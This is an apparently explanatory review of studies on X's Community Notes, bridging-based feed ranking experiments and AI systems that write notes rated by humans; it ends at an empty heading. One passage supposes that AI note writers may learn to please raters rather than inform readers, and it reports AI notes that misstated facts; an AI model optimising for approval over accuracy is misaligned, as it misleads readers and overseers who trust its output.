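Reposts show what people do in public, but measuring belief takes surveys. In April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues showed Twitter users potentially misleading tweets, some with notes and some without. Those who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. But notes had no significant effect on whether people called the tweet "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect some readers accept that a particular fact is wrong but still feel the tweet expresses a larger truth.

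In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) tested why people trust notes. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw only the posts. The others saw each misleading post with a short warning from expert fact-checkers, the same warning from community fact-checkers, or a real Helpful note that explained the problem.

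| | Average trust in the correction (0 to 1) | Increase in how misleading the post seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Expert warning | 0.59 | 7.1 points |
| Community warning | 0.57 | 6.0 points |
| Note with an explanation | 0.63 | 9.6 points |

The increases are on a 100-point scale, compared with the group that saw only the posts. People trusted the community warning without an explanation slightly less than the expert one, so the explanation helped, but coming from ordinary users doesn't seem to have given notes their advantage. Notes did better than expert warnings among both Biden and Trump supporters, though the gain was smallest, at 2.3 points of trust, when Trump supporters saw a correction to a post that suited their politics.

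The experiment had no expert-written explanation, so it can't show whether readers would trust a community note more than a professional fact-check of similar length. *Trust the crowd* (Vu and Saling, 2026) made that comparison. It asked 102 people from Australia, Britain and the United States how likely six claims about homelessness were to be true, then asked again after showing them corrections in the style of either Community Notes or Reuters Fact Check. Average confidence in the four false claims fell from 55% to 47% with the notes and from 55% to 49% with the expert checks.

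The difference between the two groups was not significant, but with only about 50 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The paper's subtitle therefore goes too far in saying crowdsourced fact-checking is "as effective" as the expert kind. No group answered twice without seeing a correction, so part of the drop may have come from people reconsidering their first answer. The abstract says participants became less willing to retweet the information, but the change was not significant for the false claims. The researchers also wrote the notes themselves instead of using a crowd. At most, the experiment suggests readers don't react very differently to the two formats.

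Notes could also affect how people see posts without notes. If readers get used to seeing notes on false posts, they may take a missing note as a sign that a post is true. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. It could undo part of the benefit of notes, because most misleading posts never get a visible one. Slaughter and colleagues say that they can't test for this effect with their data.

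### What authors do after a correction

A displayed note does make authors more likely to delete that particular post. Using the posts from their 2026 study, Chuai and colleagues compared deletions on either side of the 0.40 threshold and found that the odds of deletion were 94.3% higher for posts with a displayed note. Most authors may still leave noted posts up. If 5% would have deleted the post anyway, a 94.3% increase in the odds raises that to about 9%.

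A note might also discourage authors by making them lose followers. To test this, *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (Bobek and Pröllochs, 2025) tracked the daily follower counts of 2,142 accounts that had written 3,516 posts with proposed notes in 2024. Some notes appeared on the day of the post, others up to three days later and others never, so the researchers could compare accounts whose notes were already visible with those whose notes were not.

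On average, notes changed daily follower growth by only 0.01 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.14 to +0.16. That rules out a mass departure, but noted accounts had been growing by about 0.27% a day before their notes appeared, so a note could still halve an author's usual growth without the study detecting it. Larger accounts did grow 0.08 points a day more slowly when the note appeared on the day of the post. Bobek and Pröllochs suggest that followers stay because they like the author or share their politics, and that notes mainly influence people who don't follow the account. This fits the finding that strangers respond more strongly to notes.

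Authors lose little when a note appears on their posts, so they have little reason to change. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared, using accounts whose posts had proposed notes that stayed hidden as the comparison. The data included 11.9 million original posts, and a GPT model judged which of a large sample were misleading.

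After an author's first displayed note, the number of posts changed by −0.1%, with a margin of error from −2.7% to +2.6%. This narrow range makes a substantial average change in how much people post very unlikely. The number of misleading posts rose by 3.8%, which was not statistically significant. That estimate covers only the four days before and after the note, so it could easily miss a slower change in behaviour.

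The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand posted 10.2% more after a note. Their misleading posts rose by 8.3%, although this was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The share of their posts that were misleading did not change detectably, so they seem to have posted more of everything. They may have been reacting defensively to a public correction, or the noted post may have brought them a burst of attention that encouraged them to post more. The comparison accounts should control for some of the effect of attention, but the study can't rule it out.

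The study also leaves out accounts that had been suspended, deleted or made private before the researchers collected the data, so it would miss any authors who left X after a correction. For those who stayed, the evidence suggests that a note affects the post it appears on but does not make the author more careful.

### Bridging, or any visible correction?

It is still unclear how much bridging contributes to these effects. The studies of real posts compare posts with and without a displayed note. Every displayed note had to pass X's bridging rule, so the studies measure the combined effect of showing readers a correction and choosing it by bridging. A note chosen by majority vote, or written by a professional, might slow a post just as much.

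The most direct comparison of bridging with the old supermajority rule is a survey that Wojcik and colleagues ran in December 2021, while they were still choosing an algorithm. Notes selected by matrix factorization, the bridging method, made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes selected by the supermajority rule. Bridging also raised the share of people who found the notes helpful, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans.

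This supports bridging, but the survey covered only 38 notes, and the researchers used it to choose among eight algorithms. The algorithm that does best in such a test has probably had some luck, so its advantage is likely to shrink in a second test. In the April 2022 survey, the effect of notes selected by matrix factorization was 26%, down from 41%. Luck may not explain the whole difference, because that survey used different notes, including some that scored too low for public display. It also did not include notes chosen by the old rule, so it can't show whether bridging was still ahead.

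In the 2026 study of reposts, notes with higher intercepts reduced reposts more. This is a further clue, but the difference may arise because some errors are easier to prove than others. If a note shows that a photograph is ten years old, raters on both sides will find it helpful and readers will stop sharing the post, whether or not bridging selected the note.

Corrections also work without bridging. Chuai and colleagues cite Meta's internal figures, according to which labels on false election posts reduced total sharing by about 8%. The reduction for notes on X was larger, at 14.9%, but the platforms, the posts and the form of the corrections all differed.

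Bridging could even reduce the total effect of notes, because waiting for agreement from both sides takes time and keeps many notes hidden. A simpler rule that published notes within two hours might prevent more reposts even if each note were less convincing, although it would also publish more bad notes. To measure bridging's contribution, X would have to randomly assign posts to different selection rules and publish notes as soon as they qualified under the assigned rule. Comparing the total effect on posts under each rule would then capture both note quality and delay.

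## Bridging in social media feeds

Notes on different subjects do not compete, so a note about a hurricane and a note about a celebrity can both pass the 0.40 threshold. A feed has a limited number of slots, so each post competes with posts on every other subject. Ranking a feed by a bridging score therefore affects which posts about immigration people see and whether they see any.

The feedback is less clear too. Community Notes asks raters whether a note is helpful, while feed users mostly click, like, share and reply. A platform can count likes from both sides, but a like may mean agreement, loyalty to a friend or amusement at a joke.

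Feeds are also personalized. A note intercept is the same for every reader, but a feed is useful largely because it shows a gardener and a chess player different posts. The ranking therefore has to combine bridging with a prediction of what each person wants. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn accept that giving bridging more weight means giving engagement less, but they leave open how much the two conflict in practice.

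### Approval from both sides or qualities of the text

A platform can look for posts that both sides approve of, or for posts written in a way that should help people understand each other. Meta used the first approach when it added "diverse engagement" to its comment ranking in 2021. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (Goldberg et al., 2024) reports that this had led to less polarizing content, fewer views of bullying comments and fewer rule violations in Meta's internal experiments. These results don't show whether readers came to think differently of each other.

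Jigsaw's classifiers take the second approach. One scores curiosity, which means trying to understand another person or idea better, and another scores whether a comment uses a personal story to support its point. A courteous comment can still appeal to only one side, while a comment like "Both parties wasted our money on that stadium" may please both sides but score badly for respect.

Piccardi and colleagues (2024) hypothesize in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* that feeds increase affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other, by showing them polarizing content. If so, the wording of a post matters more than which side it comes from, which is a reason to analyze the text directly. But classifiers make their own mistakes. Earlier civility classifiers disproportionately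 flagged comments in African-American English and comments about experiences of racism.

*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) reports a small experiment that tested ranking by approval with real votes. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, first voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 participants then reported their beliefs on those topics, saw a feed of three posts, and reported their beliefs again. The researchers chose the posts at random, by total engagement, by approval from the participant's own side, by approval from both sides, or by how much they expected a post to improve the group's accuracy.

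The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) reports that feeds based on approval from the participant's own side led to the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, although participants found them more insightful. Bridging increased agreement between liberals and conservatives on some topics but not others. The experiment measured beliefs right after participants saw three posts, so it can't show how months of bridging would affect people's feelings about the other party.

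### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five ranking algorithms on 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 presidential election. Participants installed a browser extension. Whenever they opened a feed, the extension fetched roughly the first 50 posts and sent the text to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. The control group's posts went through the same server unchanged, so both groups experienced the same delay.

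Stray and colleagues chose the first two algorithms themselves, and the other three came from a competition that experts judged.

- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up according to the average of six Jigsaw scores: reasoning, personal story, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic started from the same average, then subtracted half of a score for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering, and half of a toxicity score. A post with 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on the three parts would get 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3.
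- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that defied party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with other such posts that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

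Diverse Approval is the closest of the five to ranking by approval across groups. GPT-4o-mini gave each post under consideration two ratings from 1 to 5, for how valuable, interesting and engaging the average Republican and the average Democrat would find it. The lower rating was the bridging score, as in Remesh's minimum-approval score, and had to be at least 3. But no actual Republicans or Democrats voted, and the researchers did not systematically check the model's ratings.

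The table compares each algorithm with the control group. Polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. Bold marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | Affective polarization | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
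| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five pooled | **−0.027** | **−0.038** | **−0.37** | **+0.32** | **−0.20** |

The polarization index combines the gap in how warmly people feel towards each party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100, with the gap in how comfortable they are having friends from each party. The gap in warmth averaged about 40 points and shrank by 1.5. In the United States it has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth. The 1.5-point change narrowly missed statistical significance on its own, but the change in the full index was significant. The pooled results showed no significant change in empathy towards the other party, support for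 political violence, well-being or knowledge of the news.

The user experience index covers meaningful connections, useful information, upsetting experiences and content that seems bad for the world. Challenging Stereotypes and Add News account for most of its decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that these two may have crowded out content people valued by adding posts from accounts they didn't follow. But Diverse Approval also added posts from outside sources without a similar decline, so unfamiliar accounts can't be the whole explanation.

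### How much of the result is due to bridging

The pooled fall in polarization is weak evidence that bridging in particular reduces polarization. Add News, which had the largest effect, selects posts by the reliability of their source, not by approval from both sides or compassionate wording. Uprank Bridging had a significant effect only when the researchers also pushed toxic posts down, although the difference between the two versions was not significant.

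Diverse Approval's result is too uncertain to count as a failure. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.046 to +0.024, which includes no effect and an effect as large as Add News's. It also had less time to take effect than the two Jigsaw-based algorithms, which started on September 6. Diverse Approval started on X and Reddit in early October and on Facebook on October 21, eight days before the first follow-up survey opened. The team also changed the algorithm's sources and filters several times during the trial.

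All five estimates point towards less polarization, but they share a control group, so a chance change in that group would move all of them together. The researchers also registered about ten main outcomes in advance. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result. But similar experiments found similar effects. Piccardi and colleagues reduced the gap in warmth by 2.1 points after ten days on X, and an experiment that had Facebook users subscribe to news from the other side reduced it by 0.96 points. Meta's experiments during the 2020 election, however, found no effect. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post from the ranking project, attributes this to what Meta tested, such as chronological feeds and fewer reshares.

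The pooled figures for time need more caution because they seem to reflect mainly the two Jigsaw-based algorithms. They are almost identical to the paper's separate results for those two combined, whereas a simple average of all five algorithms gives a rise on X of only 0.13 minutes, compared with the reported 0.32. This is probably because the statistical model compares people only with others who enrolled at the same time and have the same start date. Most of the control group has the early start date of the Jigsaw-based algorithms, so the three later algorithms have few control users for comparison and hardly affect the pooled figures.

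The reported rise in time spent on X, about 19 seconds a day on an average of three minutes, thus mostly reflects ranking by the text of posts. Under Diverse Approval, time on X fell by half a minute, or about 17%, and people also liked, shared and commented less. A loss of that size would matter to a platform that earns money from attention. Other redesigns may avoid this loss. In a Bluesky experiment, also around the 2024 election, more diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable (Northwestern University, 2026).

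### Who stayed, and why a platform might see larger effects

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. Only 3,739 of those (40%) answered the final survey in January 2025, while the original plan had allowed for up to 80%. Response rates were about the same in the treated and control groups, so dropouts probably didn't cause the difference between the groups. But the participants were not typical users. Most came through market research companies, all used the Chrome browser on a computer, and 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic.

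The extension could not change feeds on phones. It recorded an average of eight to nine minutes a day on the three platforms, while about half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. For many participants, the new ranking therefore affected only a small part of what they saw.

This is one reason why Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking. They also expect less polarized users to share less polarizing posts, which would affect their friends' feeds. Politicians, journalists and other creators would also have a reason to change what they publish, as Ovadya argues. The trial couldn't test this, because creators had no incentive to change their posts for the few thousand people using the extension.

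The argument about phones is plausible if the effect grows with exposure. The effect on creators is harder to predict. If a platform rewards compassionate wording, some creators will become more considerate, while others will learn to make the same attacks in politer words. Ranking by approval makes disguised attacks less likely to succeed, because people on the other side would still have to like the post, but creators could respond by avoiding difficult subjects.

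### Why controversial topics sink

In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied how bridging would rank 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A simple version of bridging improved the quality of the websites among the top-ranked links, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

For example, a feed might have three slots and six candidate posts, and each post's bridging score might be the lower of the two sides' approval rates.

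| Post | Left | Right | Bridging score | Compared with the topic's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a rare orchid | 70% | 65% | **65** | +10 |
| Guide to growing tomatoes | 60% | 55% | **55** | 0 |
| Joke about slugs | 50% | 45% | **45** | −10 |
| Report on delays in asylum courts | 40% | 35% | 35 | **+20** |
| Attack on deportations | 65% | 5% | 5 | −10 |
| Attack on migrants | 5% | 60% | 5 | −10 |

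The three gardening posts fill the feed. The asylum report has far more support across the divide than any other post about immigration, but it scores lower than a joke about slugs. Its score is low mainly because people who disagree about immigration rarely like the same posts about it.

The effect on incentives may be worse than the effect on readers. Contrary to Ovadya's intent, this rule gives a politician who writes a fair post about asylum less reach than one who posts a picture of an orchid.

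Community Notes also publishes a smaller share of notes on divisive subjects. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, it publishes 6.3% of notes about Israel and Gaza, compared with 27.2% of those about scams and fraud. People can still see posts about a subject when the notes on it aren't published, but bridging-based ranking in a feed could make the posts themselves disappear.

Milli and colleagues suggest taking topics into account. A platform could decide how many slots each topic gets, then use bridging to fill them. With two slots for gardening and one for immigration, the feed would show the orchid, the tomatoes and the asylum report. The platform could also subtract the topic's average score from each post's score, as in the last column, which puts the asylum report first.

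Both methods require someone to define the topics. If "politics" is a single topic, posts about road repairs will displace posts about abortion, just as gardening posts displaced immigration posts. The first method also requires someone to set each topic's share of the feed, an editorial decision that can't be derived from bridging scores. Diverse Approval used a rough version of the first method, replacing political and social posts only with others of that kind and keeping them at 15% or more of the feed. Posts on the most divisive political issues could still be displaced by other political posts.

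### Guaranteeing large groups a place

Even when a topic stays in the feed, bridging may show only the views in the middle. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, imagine a platform for fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. The only posts both groups like are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams, so bridging fills the top of the page with posts about him.

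The proposed remedy is a rule from voting theory called justified representation. Suppose a platform has n users and highlights k comments. Whenever a group of at least n/k users all approve the same comment, the highlighted comments must include one that at least one member of the group approves. Among the selections that meet this condition, the platform picks the one with the highest total score, which can measure engagement, bridging or civility.

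Suppose there are three slots and six users, with users 1, 2 and 3 on the left and 4, 5 and 6 on the right. Users 1 and 4 both approve the same three comments. Users 2 and 3 approve only a fourth comment, and users 5 and 6 only a fifth. The minimum-approval score is one third for each of the first three comments and zero for the other two, so bridging selects the first three, and four of the six users see nothing they approve. With six users and three slots, a group of two that approves the same comment is large enough to deserve representation. The platform must therefore highlight the fourth and fifth comments, which leaves one slot for a bridging comment. Everyone is then represented, but the total bridging score drops from 1 to one third.

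Revel and colleagues prove that the total can't fall by more than a factor of k with this score, so the example is the worst case for three slots. The loss is much smaller when users form a few groups, each with a comment that all its members like. With g such groups and k > g slots, the factor is at most k/(k − g), because one comment per group satisfies the guarantee and the best-scoring comments can fill the remaining slots. With two groups and ten slots, the factor is at most 1.25, so the total falls by at most 20%.

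They tested the rule on answers about campus protests from two Remesh sessions with about 300 participants each. For each of ten questions they selected eight comments, using three different scores.

| Score | Unrepresented without the rule | Unrepresented with the rule | Average loss of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | About 5% |
| Minimum approval across left, centre and right | 15% | 4% | About 6% |
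| Jigsaw's bridging attributes | 4% | 2% | About 15% |

People are unrepresented here if they approve none of the eight comments. The bridging score left almost as many people unrepresented as a simple count of approvals did. The rule reduced that number with little downside and without using participants' political labels.

Jigsaw's classifiers represented the most people even without the rule, though they do not use votes. This may be partly an artefact of Remesh's predictions, which supplied most of the votes. Revel and colleagues suspect that Remesh may predict more approval for longer comments, which the classifiers may also favour. Stray and colleagues later dropped one of these classifiers, which was meant to detect nuance, because it mostly detected length.

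The experiment only reranked old comments, so it can't show how people would react to the new selection. On a live platform, someone would also have to decide whether the rule counts all users or only those who saw the post. The guarantee is modest, since a group counts as represented if just one member is satisfied. With eight slots, it protects only groups that make up at least an eighth of the users, and it also applies when what such a group agrees on is a smear.

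## Notes written by AI and selected by human raters

A feed can only rank existing posts, and on a divisive subject there may be none that both sides like. An AI system can try to write one. X has used AI this way for Community Notes since September 2025. AI writers propose notes, human contributors rate them, and the same algorithm that scores human-written notes determines which ones appear. A year later, AI systems were writing more than half of the notes that X displayed.

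The most detailed description of the system is *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Brad Miller and five colleagues. All six work on Community Notes, so outside studies are an important check on their claims.

### Admission and quotas

Almost anyone can run an AI writer. It needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number that isn't already a Community Notes contributor. A new writer starts with test notes that contributors don't rate, and X runs three automatic checks on the latest 50:

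- At least 95% of the notes must have working links.
- A classifier trained to spot harassment and abuse must clear at least 98% of them.
- A model called ClaimOpinion scores how well each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the weakest fifth of past Helpful notes, and no more than 30% may score below the weakest twentieth.

A writer can pass with mostly mediocre notes, so these checks keep out broken and abusive bots but don't select the best ones. Of the 65 accounts that had begun the process by June 2026, only five failed on ClaimOpinion, while 28 stopped before submitting any notes for rating and 32 submitted notes.

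The number of notes an admitted writer may submit depends on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, as a share of all its notes. X calculates this over the last 14 days and the last 100 notes, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day figure leaves out notes that have no verdict and fewer than ten ratings, so writers don't lose quota for covering obscure posts.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
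|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The limit rises linearly between these points. A writer with 15 Helpful and three Not Helpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 12% and may submit 110 notes a day. New writers may submit ten a day, and no writer may submit more than five times its recent daily average. A writer's limit falls to five notes a day if three of its last five verdicts were Not Helpful, and to two if eight of its last ten were.

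This standard is hard to meet. Miller and colleagues report that 10.4% of human notes become Helpful and 9.0% Not Helpful, excluding notes with few ratings and no verdict. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that rate would be limited to five notes a day, the minimum allowance.

### How posts reach the writers

Human contributors can write notes on any post, but AI writers have to choose from four feeds that X builds from posts its users have questioned. A post enters the largest feed after a single indirect sign of doubt, such as a user asking Grok whether it is true. It moves into smaller feeds as people explicitly request a note.

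| Feed | What a post needs | Posts per day | Median age of posts | Share of posts with a Helpful human note that the feed includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, with the strongest demand | 428 | 10 hours | 24% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10 hours | 53% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 9 hours | 70% |
| XXL | One indirect sign | 24,389 | 3 hours | 73% |

Every admitted writer can use the Small feed. The other feeds require at least 100 notes, a hit rate of 5% and no more than 10% Not Helpful notes. For the XXL feed, a writer also needs 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes in the past 90 days.

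Posts in the Small feed are more likely to deserve a note, but they are also likely to be old, so a writer limited to this feed usually writes its notes after most of the damage is done. The XXL feed has fresher posts, but most of them will never get a Helpful note, and a writer will soon lose its quota if it can't pick out the ones that will.

### Sparing the raters' attention

In June 2026, 54% of the notes still without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, and a note needs roughly ten to reach Helpful status. X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, therefore uses several predictive models to choose which notes to show raters.

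1. The Notable Post Model estimates whether any note on a post could become Helpful, using the post's text, author and engagement. It discards 83% of the posts in the XXL feed but keeps about three quarters of those that get a Helpful human note.
2. Two versions of Grok, one of them specially trained on Community Notes data, research the post. Each writes up to three notes or declines, and ClaimOpinion picks the best from each.
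3. Other models reject weak drafts. One predicts whether raters will find the note helpful, and another compares it with the writer's recent successes and failures. A third looks at screenshots of the post and of the cited pages. If a note says that a photograph is old, the source has to show the same photograph.
4. Once contributors have given a note three ratings, the Deletion Model starts checking it every minute. It looks at how raters on each side and in the middle have voted, and deletes notes that are unlikely to become Helpful. These still count against the writer's quota.

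From June 2 to June 29, 2026, the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 became Helpful. Its notes made up 52% of all Helpful notes but received only 22% of contributors' ratings.

Much of that efficiency probably comes from removing notes early. When the Deletion Model is very confident, it can remove a note after three or four ratings. If those first raters were unrepresentative, the note is removed before other raters can correct the result.

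### How AI came to write most published notes

In November 2025, eight AI accounts were writing 5–10% of the notes visible each day, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Indicator put the AI share at 11% in December and about 18% in early January 2026. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *Briefing* that it was 22.9% in mid-February, and Mantzarlis was confident that it would reach 50% by December. Indicator found that it reached that level in May, when eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes over three weeks.

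At the time, Indicator thought that hobbyists and researchers ran these accounts. R Street Institute's *AI Note Writers Outperform Humans on X's Community Notes Platform* also attributed the most productive ones to small-scale operators and used this to argue against state AI laws that would burden small developers. After X released the Community Writer's code, it emerged that X itself ran the bots behind most published notes. *Briefing* (DiResta, Mantzarlis and Silverman, 2026) reports that six accounts using the Community Writer wrote 55% of all Helpful notes in September 2026 and more than 90% of the notes that AI writers contributed.

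### Whether AI notes are better

R Street Institute compared 31,464 notes by 24 AI writers with the human notes from September 2025 to March 2026.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Became Helpful | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Helpful, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per Helpful note | 304 | 908 |
| Median time from writing to verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

AI notes became Helpful more often than human notes in every main topic category, including politics, where 15.8% did, nearly three times the human rate. But the two groups had different tasks. AI writers can only say that a post is misleading, while human writers can also say that it isn't, in notes that can't become Helpful. Excluding those notes raises the overall human rate from 8.9% to about 10.8%. AI writers also choose from posts that users have already questioned, which probably attract more raters.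 The comparison of verdicts is also limited, because only about a fifth of AI notes and an eighth of human notes had received one.

Li and Bakker (2026) made a fairer comparison in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. They built an AI note writer at MIT, ran it on X for three months from November 2025, and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Li and Bakker are less independent than R Street because they have both published research with X's staff.

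Their AI notes became Helpful 13.1% of the time, compared with 18.0% for human notes. Timing probably explains the gap. When a post had both kinds of note, the human note came first 66% of the time, and human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. To correct for this, Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then had a real but small advantage, with an average note intercept of 0.21 compared with 0.18 for human notes. The difference in how many notes would have reached Helpful status was not statistically significant.

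In the individual ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters both scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker describe this as an advantage across the political spectrum, but there was hardly any difference among right-leaning raters.

Miller and colleagues found in June 2026 that X's Community Writer had a higher rate of Helpful notes than human writers and other AI writers, among notes with enough ratings to judge. DiResta puts the success rate of X's bots at about 9% when deleted notes are counted, which is similar to other leading bots and below some of the most prolific human writers. The findings are compatible because Miller and colleagues compare X's writer with the average of each group, while DiResta compares it with the best. Miller and colleagues also leave out many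 notes with few ratings.

X's bots differ in speed from the AI writers that outsiders have studied. When the Community Writer and another writer both wrote about a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time. Other AI writers took 95% of their posts from the Small and Large feeds, where posts are typically ten hours old, which may be why Li and Bakker's writer usually came second. R Street's finding that AI saves no time covers only the wait after someone has written a note, so it doesn't conflict with either result.

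### More notes, but fewer by people

The number of notes reaching Helpful status each day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025, just before X admitted the first AI writer, and September 20, 2026. Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. As evidence, they cite the posts that had a Helpful note in June. Humans had proposed no notes on 42% of these posts, and AI writers had proposed none on 30%.

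AI notes also seem to have replaced some human ones. For every 100 Helpful notes before AI writers arrived, there were 186 a year later. If X's six accounts wrote 55% of those, everyone else wrote about 84. The 86% increase and the 55% share don't cover exactly the same period, but the 84 includes notes by other AI writers, so the drop in human notes would be larger. Miller and colleagues suppose that people often saw an AI note, found it good enough and chose not to write their own.

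This decline may not have hurt readers, who got far more notes in total. Indicator reports that the number of active human writers was already falling in 2025, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. But people still write the notes on many posts that AI writers miss, and those posts may get no notes if people stop writing because a bot usually writes one first.

### Combining notes with a simulated jury

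AI can also help when people have already written notes but can't agree on them. *Supernotes* (De, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a post announcing that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions if re-elected. One proposed note said that he lacked the authority, another was openly scornful, and a third linked to a plan to remove medical debt from credit reports. None reached Helpful status. The AI-generated Supernote combined the legal point with the actual plan and left out the scorn.

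The method works as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes 100 candidates from different combinations of the proposed notes.
2. Automatic checks remove candidates that are biased, speculative or too long, or that contain links missing from the original notes.
3. For each remaining candidate, the system draws a random jury from real Community Notes raters. A neural network trained on 2.1 million past ratings predicts how each juror would vote, using the text and the juror's rater factor and intercept.
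4. The Community Notes model turns the predicted votes into a note intercept, and the candidate with the highest one wins.

In step 3, the system draws each vote at random from the predicted probabilities instead of taking the most likely answer. If every juror has a 60% chance of voting "helpful", always taking the most likely answer would make the jury unanimous and the score far too high.

When De and colleagues tested the jury on real notes, it picked the best-rated note on a post 70% of the time, about twice as often as chance. They then showed Supernotes and the best existing notes on 100 posts to 42 Americans, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, without saying which note was which. Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. Supernotes had an average note intercept of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the existing notes.

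Neither average reaches the 0.40 that X requires, although the researchers used only posts where the jury predicted the Supernote would score above 0.40. The jury's predictions may be too high, and each note had only about five ratings, which can keep its intercept low. Because the researchers picked posts where the jury predicted the Supernote would win, the 75.2% doesn't show how often the method would help on X.

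The simulated jury also seems to matter less than the rewriting. In a follow-up with 20 people, the jury's choice beat a randomly chosen candidate 61.5% of the time. Using a language model to merge several notes in neutral language may therefore provide much of the benefit without simulated raters.

In X's Collaborative Notes, AI revises its drafts using real feedback from people instead of predictions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts, up to May 2026. The AI system mostly adopted factual corrections and missing context, and rarely adopted opinions about whether a post deserved a note. Revised notes scored higher, especially when a suggestion had challenged the draft's main claim, but collaborative notes reached Helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone.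 Each revision counts as a new note and has to collect ratings again, and there weren't enough raters.

### Writing for the raters

So far, the quotas and filters seem to have kept AI writers from submitting more notes than raters can handle. DiResta reports that the share of notes waiting for more ratings has been fairly stable for three years.

The filters create a different problem by rewarding writers for choosing subjects on which raters agree easily. In R Street's data, 22.2% of AI notes on celebrities and entertainment became Helpful, compared with 15.8% on politics. If those were two writers' hit rates, the first could submit 500 notes a day and the second 248. The Notable Post Model has a similar effect because it learns from which posts got Helpful notes. The filters reduce the number of ratings X needs, but the subjects where people most need corrections may get fewer attempted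 notes.

An AI writer that learns from ratings may also learn to please raters rather than inform readers. The Community Writer checks for reliable sourcing as well as likely approval, and Li and Bakker found that raters, in their tags, credited AI notes with better sources and more neutral language. But R Street, Li and Bakker, and Miller and colleagues all judged AI notes by their ratings, and none had experts check whether the notes were true.

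Raters do catch some errors. CJR found an AI note claiming that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, which ignored his second term, and contributors kept it hidden. They also never approved an AI note that wrongly dated an MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. That note still spread, because contributors can see proposed notes and somebody took screenshots. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted. Bridging controls which notes X displays under a post, but a false draft can do harm before raters have finished rating it.

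### Six accounts run by X

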